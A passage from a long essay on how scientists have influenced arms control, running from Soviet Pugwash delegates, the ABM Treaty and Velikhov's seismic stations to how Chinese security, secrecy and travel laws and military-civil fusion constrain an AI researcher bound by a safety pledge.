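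American officials were making the same case directly. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, recalls that from about the beginning of 1964 influential Americans approached Soviet officials about both sides giving up missile defence. The first such appeal that he knew of reached the Soviet ambassador in Washington on 16 January. Moscow also received reports that Americans had approached a deputy foreign minister and Soviet scientists in Pugwash, and Timerbaev's job was to collect all these reports. The scientists were therefore one of several channels through which the idea reached the Soviet government.

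### What the scientists did at home

Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Millionshchikov and the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government to change its position after the 1964 talks. Both were well placed to do it. Joseph Rotblat, interviewed for Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, remembered Millionshchikov as "a very powerful figure" and said that the Academy was partly responsible for military developments.

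Their conversations with Soviet leaders are much harder to trace. Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and members of the commission on arms control, but Rani found only very limited evidence that they argued against missile defence to them directly. In one known instance, the president of the Academy, who would have discussed arms control with Pugwash colleagues, argued at a key meeting on offensive forces that the country should concentrate on deterring an attack. Soviet arms policy was secret, so more may have been said than the records show, but the most important step in the account, that the scientists' arguments reached Soviet leaders, rests mainly on inference.

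Leaders may also have learned the argument by watching the scientists. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. Government officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Evangelista thinks that a KGB agent in the Soviet group could have reported directly to the top. If so, the Politburo, the small group at the head of the party, also heard American ideas through the monitoring meant to keep delegates in line.

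The 1967 quarrel is remarkable in itself because the early delegates seem to have followed their directives closely. By 1967 the government's control over the delegation had weakened, and the government may not have had a settled position on missile defence to enforce.

The Soviet leadership was slow to change its position. Gell-Mann recalls that the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised the matter when the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, came to Glassboro, New Jersey. That was in June 1967, more than three years after the conference in India, and Kosygin spoke in favour of missile defence. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), Jeremy Stone, who later directed the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

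In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed each side two defensive systems, one around its capital and one around a missile base. In 1974 they reduced this to one system each. Neither was allowed to build a defence of its whole territory. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Who deserves the credit?

On 24 September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Academy's governing body on fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes it from the Academy's archive. Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals:

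- the Limited Test Ban Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Seabed Treaty
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the ABM Treaty
- the SALT I Treaty on offensive missiles.

The list includes most of the major arms control agreements of the previous decade, which is a reason to distrust it. Millionshchikov was reporting to the people whose support his group needed, so he had a strong incentive to claim as much as he could. His own wording is more cautious than the list: he wrote that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. Those governments could already have heard the same proposals from their own diplomats.

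The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the treaties on Millionshchikov's list, but went on developing biological weapons in secret.

Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist who belonged to none of the delegations, still gave the scientists a great deal of credit for the ABM Treaty. In *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996), he concluded that Pugwash and the study group helped American scientists bring about a radical change in Moscow's position on missile defence. He regarded the scientists as an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He thought the large conferences could not have achieved this alone, and that the scientists also needed smaller groups that met repeatedly.

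There are several other explanations. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control agreement with the United States, and this one was available. The two sides were approaching parity in nuclear weapons, which made a bargain easier. Evangelista also mentions the Soviet memory of the Second World War and the cost of the arms race. In 1960 Khrushchev had complained that missiles "are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them".

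Cost cannot explain much here. The Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, so the leaders were still willing to spend heavily on weapons. The chance to save money may have made them glad to drop a system they already doubted, but someone must first have made them doubt it.

A more serious rival explanation is technical failure. Soviet work on missile defence had gone badly, and by the time of the negotiations the leaders' advisers may all have thought that an effective system was impossible. The leaders could then have given up missile defence and lost almost nothing, without accepting the scientists' argument about crises and arms races. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that important people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology and that the scientists' argument was needed to overcome them. Soviet leaders did repeat the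 American reasoning in public and in private, but they may simply have been using language that the American negotiators would like.

Even if the technical explanation is right, Soviet experts told their leaders something unwelcome about a weapon. These experts would have been engineers and weapons scientists working inside the system, who could see that an interceptor had missed without any contact with foreign scientists. Pugwash probably gave the leadership a respectable reason to do what it was already inclined to do, which is real influence, but much less than Millionshchikov claimed.

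### A closed state that can move quickly

Evangelista explains the slow start and the eventual result by the structure of the Soviet state. In a centralised state, outside ideas have few routes to the leadership. A foreign scientist cannot lobby a legislature or persuade an independent newspaper, and must find a Soviet colleague with access to someone at the top. But once the leader accepts the idea, few institutions can delay it. In the United States, a scientist can approach dozens of members of Congress and officials, but competes with every other group doing the same, and even if the president is convinced, the Senate can still vote the idea down.

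If the argument is right, Soviet scientists should have found it easier to speak but harder to get results as the country became more open. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, reports that after 1989 advocates of disarmament were less constrained in promoting their policies but less effective in getting the government to carry them out. Other things also changed in those years, including the leaders and the economy, so this evidence supports the argument but is not a clean test of it.

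It is unclear whether the argument applies to China. Evangelista has asked whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had, and whether those leaders could carry out scientists' recommendations over the security establishment's objections. He also points out that Chinese and American citizens have had far more contact than Soviet and American citizens did, so a meeting of arms control scientists is less novel.

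### Velikhov's committee

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences in space that critics called Star Wars. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, organised a Committee of Soviet Scientists in response. A few months later the committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American physicists, who had once persuaded senior Soviet colleagues that missile defence was futile, still believed this. They did, and an American group went to Moscow that November.

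The Soviet government had reason to welcome this exchange because it opposed Reagan's plan. The committee's advice at home was less convenient for the government. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), one of the heads of the Soviet missile industry had proposed placing interceptors in orbit even before Reagan did. In 1983 Velikhov, who had developed high-power lasers, led a critical review of proposals for Soviet laser defences. The next year a group under the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the military theorist Andrei Kokoshin recommended an "asymmetric response". The group argued that the Soviet Union should not copy the American system, because countermeasures would work better and cost much less.

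Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985, took this advice. In September he told Time magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years the government phased out most of the programmes he had inherited. No other case in this history comes closer to scientists persuading an authoritarian government to restrain its own weapons research. The scientists asked it to abandon projects that powerful people in Soviet industry wanted, and they offered a cheaper alternative.

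The scientists were also fortunate that Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, and he may have listened to Velikhov because they agreed. The Central Committee had invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, and Frank von Hippel, who chaired the American federation, later learned that Velikhov already belonged to Gorbachev's circle of advisers. Most of this account also comes from participants, including Sagdeev, who helped write the 2026 article and was describing the success of his own advice.

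### The seismic stations of 1986

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests. The halt began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and after several extensions it lasted until February 1987. The Reagan administration refused to join. Its spokesmen said that the Soviet Union had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads, and that nobody could check whether it was still testing.

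That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that private organisations set up a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, but it turned out that they did.

In May 1986, Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov discussed the proposal with his colleagues, sought government approval over the weekend, and signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind. Von Hippel and colleagues do not name the official who approved the agreement.

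The agreement let foreigners bring their own instruments into a region that had been among the most secret in the country. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July with equipment that could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They and Soviet seismologists began to set up three stations around the test site, and later placed permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep. Two years later, the Soviet seismologists travelled to Nevada. The teams also used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under each site carried vibrations, which is necessary for estimating the size of a nuclear test.

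The Politburo nearly interfered. Gorbachev had asked Velikhov to brief its members, many of whom disliked opening the country in this way when the Americans had conceded nothing. After the meeting, Gorbachev wondered whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Velikhov may have embellished the story, but it suggests that whoever gave permission over the weekend had not consulted the whole Politburo. Velikhov probably had Gorbachev's backing from the start, but that is a guess.

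Evangelista's argument fits these events well. A convinced Soviet leader could override most of his colleagues by letting a project continue, and the seismologists arrived about two months after the workshop. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest nuclear tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed another six years to get a halt through the Senate.

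Gorbachev could also end the halt on nuclear testing as easily as he had begun it. Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, and the last took place in October 1990. Velikhov had no more power to prevent them than Topchiev had in 1958.

Even under Gorbachev, Velikhov did not always get permission for his proposals. In 1987 he proposed opening to visitors a laser installation at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, which the Pentagon had presented as part of a Soviet missile defence programme. The authorities refused, and the visit did not take place until 1989. The visitors found lasers so weak that an American weapons expert who saw the photographs exclaimed, "Toys!" The Soviet military had apparently kept the site closed for those two years even though opening it would have helped the Soviet case.

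### Sakharov

Velikhov and Millionshchikov worked through official channels. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did the same at first. Lüscher notes that the halt to Soviet tests in March 1958 was partly a result of Sakharov's initiative. Khrushchev abandoned the halt six months later. Sakharov later became a public critic of his government, on human rights as well as weapons.

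In August 1973 Pravda printed a letter in which forty members of the Academy condemned Sakharov. Some may have been sincerely angry that a colleague had criticised the country to foreign journalists. But as with the 198 signatures the party collected in 1957, the names alone do not show who meant it and who was afraid to refuse. In January 1980, after Sakharov criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed for almost seven years.

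Velikhov's committee started its work, advised against a Soviet Star Wars and brought the American seismologists to Kazakhstan while Sakharov was still in exile in Gorky. A young Soviet physicist comparing the two men could have concluded that it was safer to object through official channels than in public. Sakharov's treatment also made cooperation harder for Western scientists, who had to decide whether to work with an Academy whose members had denounced him. Evangelista lists human rights among the issues that could hinder such cooperation and gives Sakharov as his example.

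Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* describes how Gorbachev persuaded the Politburo to let Sakharov and his wife, Elena Bonner, return to Moscow. Sakharov returned in December 1986 and was immediately useful. The Soviet government was refusing deep cuts in nuclear missiles unless the United States accepted limits on Star Wars. Sakharov said publicly that Star Wars would collapse under its own weight, and urged Gorbachev not to miss the chance for an agreement with Reagan.

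Gorbachev soon dropped the condition, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all 2,611 of their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Sakharov may have had little influence on the decision to drop the condition, because Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had recommended it in a private memorandum in February 1987. But Sakharov had publicly contradicted his government's negotiating position, and the government did not send him back into exile in Gorky.

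## What can Chinese law and the Communist Party require of an AI researcher?

The Soviet party controlled its scientists mostly through secret decisions and directives, which historians could read only once the archives opened. China's government has written much more of its power over citizens into published law, including a series of national security laws passed or revised since 2014. Anyone can look up the duties these laws impose, but it is harder to find out how officials use them.

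Suppose a researcher at a private company in Shanghai finds a training method that makes an AI model far better at breaking into computer networks. She and her foreign colleagues have signed a pledge not to release such a method or give it to anyone who might use it, and she has also promised to warn them if she finds one. Chinese law could make either promise hard to keep.

### Duties to assist the state

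Her broadest duties come from the National Security Law, which the legislature passed in July 2015. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), defines national security broadly enough to include the welfare of the people, economic development and "other major State interests". Article 11 makes every citizen responsible for safeguarding it. Under Article 77, citizens must report signs of harmful activity, provide evidence truthfully, keep any state secrets they know, and give the necessary support to the security services, the police and military bodies. Article 79 requires companies to cooperate with security measures, so officials could also go to her employer.

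Officials could cite these articles when asking for the method. Under Article 82, the researcher may send state bodies critical suggestions about security work and complain about officials who act unlawfully. She could write to a ministry and argue that the method is too dangerous to use, much as Velikhov's colleagues argued against Soviet weapons in space. Article 83 limits exceptional restrictions on citizens' rights to those that security actually requires. But neither article gives her a right to refuse while she waits for an answer.

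The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more specific. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law (translated in Tanner, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Article 16 allows officers with the right papers to enter restricted places, question people and examine or collect files (National People's Congress, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017). Officers could visit the company, ask the researcher how the method works and take her notes.

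Article 7 also requires citizens to keep secret whatever they learn about intelligence work. If she handed over the method, she could not lawfully tell the other signers, who would still believe she had kept her word.

Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence officers may face discipline at work, a warning, up to 15 days in detention or, if the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecution. But Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights, and Article 27 lets citizens report officers who exceed their powers and forbids retaliation. Tanner found it unclear how someone would complain or sue, and thought companies might have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves. Military intelligence would be especially hard to challenge from outside because, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*,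 only the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, directs it. The legislature amended the law in April 2018, and China Justice Observer lists it as still valid.

### Does Article 7 compel anyone to spy?

Some Western writers treat Article 7 as an order to spy. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, claims the party announced in 2017 that it would compel Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. If that were right, foreign scientists should expect any Chinese colleague to pass on whatever they tell her.

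Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese law enforcement and internal security, made a more careful case, seeing signs of a shift from "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 required citizens to preserve national security, and companies and other organisations to prevent and stop spying. The new law repeatedly obliges people and organisations to help the state's intelligence work. It does not define intelligence or expressly allow people to refuse. Nor does it specify whether someone who fails to help has "obstructed" the officers, so a researcher could not know in advance whether politely declining would lead to detention.

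Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in a newspaper article that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying", because intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had conceded the main point by accepting that citizens must help. The text partly supports Gu, since Article 11 describes the agencies' task as gathering information about foreign-linked activities that harm China's security, and no article orders anyone to steal anything. But limiting intelligence work to defense protects nobody if officials decide what counts as a threat. An agency could say, perhaps truthfully, that it needed the researcher's method to protect Chinese networks from American hackers.

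The Chinese government has tried to reassure foreign customers of the telecommunications company Huawei. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that citizens and organisations must assist intelligence work, but that China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Huawei also commissioned a 37-page opinion from a Chinese law firm and submitted it to an American regulator. The policy of following local laws might give some protection to a Huawei engineer in Munich, but it doesn't protect a researcher in Shanghai, where the local law is Chinese law.

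Other writers think the wording of Article 7 matters much less than both sides assume. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish-language brief for Sweden's national China centre, argues that the law confirmed what the authorities were already doing and changed little in practice for Chinese citizens. China's legal system is part of the party-state, she writes, so power and custom make it hard for people and companies to resist official demands. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* also concludes that the recent laws only formalise existing practice, and adds that the party has often put its own interests above the law.

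Tanner and Carlsson even interpret one change to the draft law in opposite ways. The May 2017 draft named enterprises among those who had to help, while the final text names only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law, whereas Carlsson thinks they deliberately chose a vague word to cover every kind of organisation. The researcher's company would be unwise to rely on Tanner's interpretation, and Tanner himself was unsure how much relief the change would bring.

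Carlsson's argument about power is the most convincing of these. If it is right, repealing Article 7 would not make it easier for the researcher to refuse. Foreign colleagues can infer from Article 7 that an agency could ask for her help, which was already true before 2017, but the article gives them no reason to think that one has.

### Limits on what a researcher may disclose

Secrecy laws would be an obstacle to the researcher keeping her promise to warn her foreign colleagues. The legislature widened the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. Article 4, as translated in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), defines espionage to include illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government agency,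 notes that the definition used to cover only state secrets and intelligence, and that the law does not define the wider category.

Her notes could therefore fall under the law even if nobody had marked them secret. If she emailed them to another signer in London, a prosecutor could argue that a method for breaking into networks obviously concerns national security. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, described the law as a "whole-of-society approach" to any threat to national security, broadly defined. Colleagues who saw the email would have a duty to report it.

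Rules issued in December 2017 for applying the Counter-Espionage Law extend to speech. According to Carlsson, they cover people who fabricate or distort facts, or who publish information that could harm state security. She adds that Chinese officials and media have used similar language about foreign descriptions of China's territorial claims and human rights violations. A general warning about advanced AI has little to do with either subject. Signing a joint statement that accused a named Chinese laboratory of recklessness might be riskier.

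Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, explains that the legislature revised the 1988 law for the second time in February 2024, after two readings instead of the usual three, and kept its broad definition of state secrets. The new version took effect that May and introduced "work secrets", which Carlsson describes as information that does not qualify as a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

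Carlsson observes that research can naturally produce sensitive information, and that people often cannot foresee what they will find. The researcher may have been trying to make a model better at finding faults in the company's own software. Before telling anyone abroad about the result, she would have to decide whether it was a work secret, and the safest decision would be to say nothing.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, governs how people in China create, use, store and transfer data. Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or the state security authorities lawfully obtain data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Article 36 forbids them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. Training logs and model weights presumably count as data under the law, so a researcher might have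 to hand over the trained model as well as her notes.

Later regulations have not clearly narrowed these powers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that the data regulations in force since January 2025 dropped a draft clause that would have let government agencies request data from technology platforms. That change leaves the powers in the intelligence and security laws in place.

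Secrecy law would mostly help the researcher keep the method from the public, because her employer could not easily punish her for withholding something that the state also wanted withheld. But she has also pledged to keep the method from her own government, and the law is against her on that. Her promise to warn foreign colleagues is probably the most dangerous to keep, because a more useful warning would look more like an offence.

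### Party committees, trips and grants

A researcher at a public university also answers to a Communist Party committee. Under China's Higher Education Law, the university's president works under the committee's leadership. The committee directs political education and decides who heads the university's departments. Because of this power over appointments, a committee member can discourage her from signing a statement by telling her the timing is bad, without citing any security law.

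Academics at public universities normally need approval to travel abroad on official business, and organisers need approval to hold an international conference in China. Whoever approves a trip learns where the researcher is going and why, and can ask for an account of it afterwards. Officials briefed Zhou Peiyuan, who usually represented China at the Pugwash conferences, and had him report back. Academics travel far more now than in 1957, when those conferences began, so a university office may approve most trips without much interest in the subject.

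The government pays for much of the research at Chinese universities, partly through the National Natural Science Foundation of China. If reviewers reject a researcher's proposal to study dangerous AI capabilities, she may not be able to tell whether they found it scientifically weak or politically awkward. Funding can encourage researchers to agree with current policy, because it may be easier to get grants for safety work that fits it, though researchers who do such work may be entirely sincere. Some state funding also supports military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian research and industry to military development.

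AI researchers at private companies are somewhat removed from university committees and state grants. The main publicly known pressure on them concerns travel.

### Travel curbs since 2025

Press reports of new travel curbs began in early 2025. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives that March not to travel to the United States. Officials reportedly feared data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies poaching staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that the advice also covered leading researchers but was not a ban. No published order confirms the advice.

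In August 2025, *China Limits Public Employees' Travel, Clamps Down on Students Abroad* (Wong, 2025) reported tighter travel restrictions on public employees. The article appeared in a regional newspaper in Thailand and is weak evidence on its own, but if the report is right, the restrictions would matter for academics at public universities.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had told some startup founders, researchers and executives at private companies that they needed approval before going abroad. Previously, some private-sector AI engineers had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and named Alibaba and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, as companies with staff under the restrictions. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent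 at private firms*.

China had restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms for years. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials were now deciding whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, rather than only on seniority or employer. The sources did not know how far down the hierarchy the restrictions went. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

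The same report discusses Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore and that Meta had acquired for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase, although Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily linked to the deal. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the deal. This is the most specific case in the reporting, but it concerned a sale to an American buyer and had nothing to do with AI safety.

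Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law already provided a legal basis for exit bans, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) explains. The revised Counter-Espionage Law also allows immigration authorities to help enforce it by restricting exit and entry, according to the legal commentary website Mondaq. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation that added a new ground for exit bans. The regulation took effect on 15 September.

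Article 4 of the regulation, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), says authorities may bar citizens from leaving China for breaking rules on exporting goods or technology in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) notes that the commerce ministry is among the bodies that can decide on such a ban. Article 4 sets a term of six months to three years for some other exit bans, but none for this one. A researcher who explained a controlled technique at a foreign workshop might therefore be barred from leaving again after she returned to China.

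The regulation also lets immigration officers look into a trip before it starts. Under Article 3, a traveller's reasons must be true and lawful, and officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check them. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) adds that whoever issues an invitation is responsible for its accuracy. If the researcher described an AI safety meeting as a holiday, officers could stop her for giving a false reason. Article 6 requires written notice of an exit ban and of how to challenge it, but lets officials withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security.

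Han Kun stresses that the new ground requires an actual violation and that officials may not restrict someone solely because of their job or employer. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was less confident. He told AFP that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will understand the rules only once there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Both could be right, since Han Kun is describing the text and Chong is describing how officials are likely to use it.

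The approval system that Bloomberg described does not fit Han Kun's interpretation. It applies to people whom officials consider important, whether or not they have broken any rule. Officials also began using it months before the regulation took effect. If Bloomberg's sources are right, this supports Carlsson's argument that official power in China does not depend on the latest statute.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the restrictions had spread to families. According to the Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel*, the spouses and children of some AI executives, including founders of significant startups and heads of important AI companies, now need government approval even for short trips. Officials may still approve the trips, but a founder whose daughter wants to study abroad has another reason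 to avoid displeasing them.

### Legal powers and known cases

Chinese law threatens a researcher's control over her pledge more than her belief in it, her authorship of it or her permission to make it. Intelligence officers could demand her notes and the company's data, and she would have no clear right to refuse. It is less clear whether Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law would let them order her to start a new line of dangerous research. They would have little need for that power. Her employer could assign the work, and would still have the method if she resigned.

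None of these reports or legal analyses describes officials forcing an AI researcher to break a safety pledge. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because the law would forbid the researcher to reveal her dealings with intelligence officers. Officials may never have asked, either because few AI safety pledges cover anything they want or because companies already give them what they need.

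There is more evidence of officials restricting permission to travel, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. The reported curbs would let officials decide which researchers can meet foreign colleagues in person. But none of the reports names anyone who lost a trip because of a safety statement, and the reported reasons for the curbs are concerns about technology and staff leaving China. Researchers can also sign a statement by email, which Zhou could not do in 1960, so travel curbs are more likely to prevent frank conversations in person than to stop someone from signing.

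These rules affect belief less directly than the other conditions. Article 78 of the National Security Law requires employers to educate their staff about national security, but a lecture on espionage is unlikely to change what the researcher thinks of her own method.

None of these laws requires officials to write a scientist's statement, so she can still write it herself. But secrecy law may influence her wording. If she warns only that AI could "pose serious risks", foreign readers may think she has nothing specific in mind, when she may be leaving out a particular training method because describing it could send her to prison.

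## Does military-civil fusion stop a Chinese researcher from refusing military work?

China's security laws let officials demand results that a researcher already has. Getting civilian researchers to work for the military year after year is harder, and military-civil fusion is the government's main policy for doing so. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, claimed that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". If he was right, a Chinese scientist could not keep a promise to stay out of weapons research without breaking the law.

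In a 2021 policy brief for the American think tank CNAS, *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found no law requiring researchers to share technology with the military. They trace a related claim, that China's constitution requires this sharing, to confusion between the state constitution and the Communist Party's own. In October 2017 the Party added military-civil fusion to a list of strategies in its constitution, which binds only party members. The legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by late 2018, but made little progress on it in the next two years.

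### How the policy works

Chinese leaders have wanted to bring the civilian and defence sectors closer together since the end of the Mao era. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes a first version from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms manufacturers to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, and wants the two sectors close enough for the military to draw on civilian technology and talent. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but the goals seem unchanged.

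A central commission oversees the policy. The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), the government's defence industry agency, supervises some universities and has joint programmes with others. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department and Science and Technology Commission often fund university projects. Local governments run their own industrial parks and schemes, which officials have tried to standardise with little success.

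These bodies work largely through money and access. Since about 2015, the military has put more of its purchasing on public platforms where private companies can bid. CNAS counted more than 35 investment funds for fusion, with over $68.5 billion in planned funding, though some apparently don't spend what they raise or overstate how much they raised. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts at least 68 universities that officials describe as part of the defence system or that SASTIND supervises. Its first survey of Chinese universities found nearly 200 defence laboratories and 400 officially designated defence research fields at nearly 100 civilian universities, according to ThePrint. A professor at one of these universities may have no involvement with its defence laboratories.

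Military-civil fusion had fallen well short of its aim when Kania and Laskai wrote. Chinese experts estimated that in 2019 only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. State arms manufacturers still dominated the business. Companies needed a special licence to develop advanced weapons. Only about 1,000 private companies held one in 2016, and companies with foreign investors were ineligible.

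Those figures are now old. In April 2023, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that it must recognise fusion as a "consequential component" of China's strategy to overtake the United States, especially in new technologies such as AI.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military?

The best recent evidence comes from contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices in which the Chinese military announced the winner of an AI-related contract between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices by keyword, used language models to sort them and extract details, and checked a portion by hand. The purchases included drones, translation software and logistics systems.

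At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more and classified them by the ownership they disclosed. Of these, 243 (72 percent) were companies that reported no state ownership, 55 were research institutions (mostly civilian universities), and the remaining 40 were state-owned companies.

Companies without declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies still received most of the money, $242.9 million against $100.8 million for the other companies and $43.4 million for research institutions. Contracts won by state-owned companies averaged about $747,000, over four times the average for the other two groups. The total for research institutions is probably too low, because 36 percent of their notices gave no value.

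McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents all of the military's AI purchases. It excludes classified purchases, and the contracts with known values total only $535.5 million, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The 72 percent is a share of repeat suppliers, so it does not show that most private AI companies work for the military, and it does not contradict the old estimate that hardly any did.

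Some of the new suppliers also have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts and has sold a combat drone to the military's missile force, was founded in 2016 and received investment from two regional governments. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, so nobody had to press a reluctant civilian into military work.

The universities are more relevant to a scientist's pledge. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Both had signed cooperation agreements with state arms manufacturers. But East China Normal University, which ASPI had rated a low risk for military links, won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. The contracts were for applied work with clear military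 uses, rather than basic research that happened to interest the military.

### Available to the army, or paid by it?

American officials have often treated every civilian laboratory in China as available to the army. Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US military officer, warned that Google's work in China could benefit the Chinese military even if all its partners were civilians. On this view, a researcher's refusal hardly matters, because the military can get what it wants from her institution anyway.

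Kania and Laskai thought fusion was uneven and relied more on incentives than on coercion. They conceded that the party-state can make a company hand over a particular technology without a law, but argued that coercion cannot produce the long cooperation needed to build a modern weapon, which involves thousands of suppliers and tens of thousands of components. Companies also find ways to resist. When the internet regulator demanded user data from the taxi company Didi, Didi was reluctant at first and then delivered it printed on paper. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused the central bank's request for data for a credit-scoring scheme. However, these were disputes with civilian regulators over commercial interests, and a company might be more careful with the army. A lone professor also has much less bargaining power than Alibaba.

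The contract data fit the second view better. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the AI contracts, and well over half won nothing. The true number of losing bidders is higher, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. Companies have good reason to compete, since margins can exceed those on civilian sales and registered suppliers get subsidies. If the military could order any laboratory to work for it, it would have less need for tenders, though it might still want them to find a good price. The military also awards contracts by private invitation, and a university would probably find it harder to decline an invitation than to ignore a public notice.

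The contract data cannot rule out the American officials' worry that Chinese officials could seize a civilian result. Seizures may be rare, but one would be enough to defeat a pledge about a single dangerous method. The evidence suggests that a researcher can often stay out of routine military work if she wants to, but her refusal will achieve little because the military has thousands of other bidders to choose from.

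### Three kinds of refusal

Suppose a robotics professor at a civilian university in Wuhan writes navigation software for farm drones. A military institute invites bids for software to steer drone swarms. She may want to refuse the contract, refuse to work on swarms at all, or stop the military from using the software she has already published.

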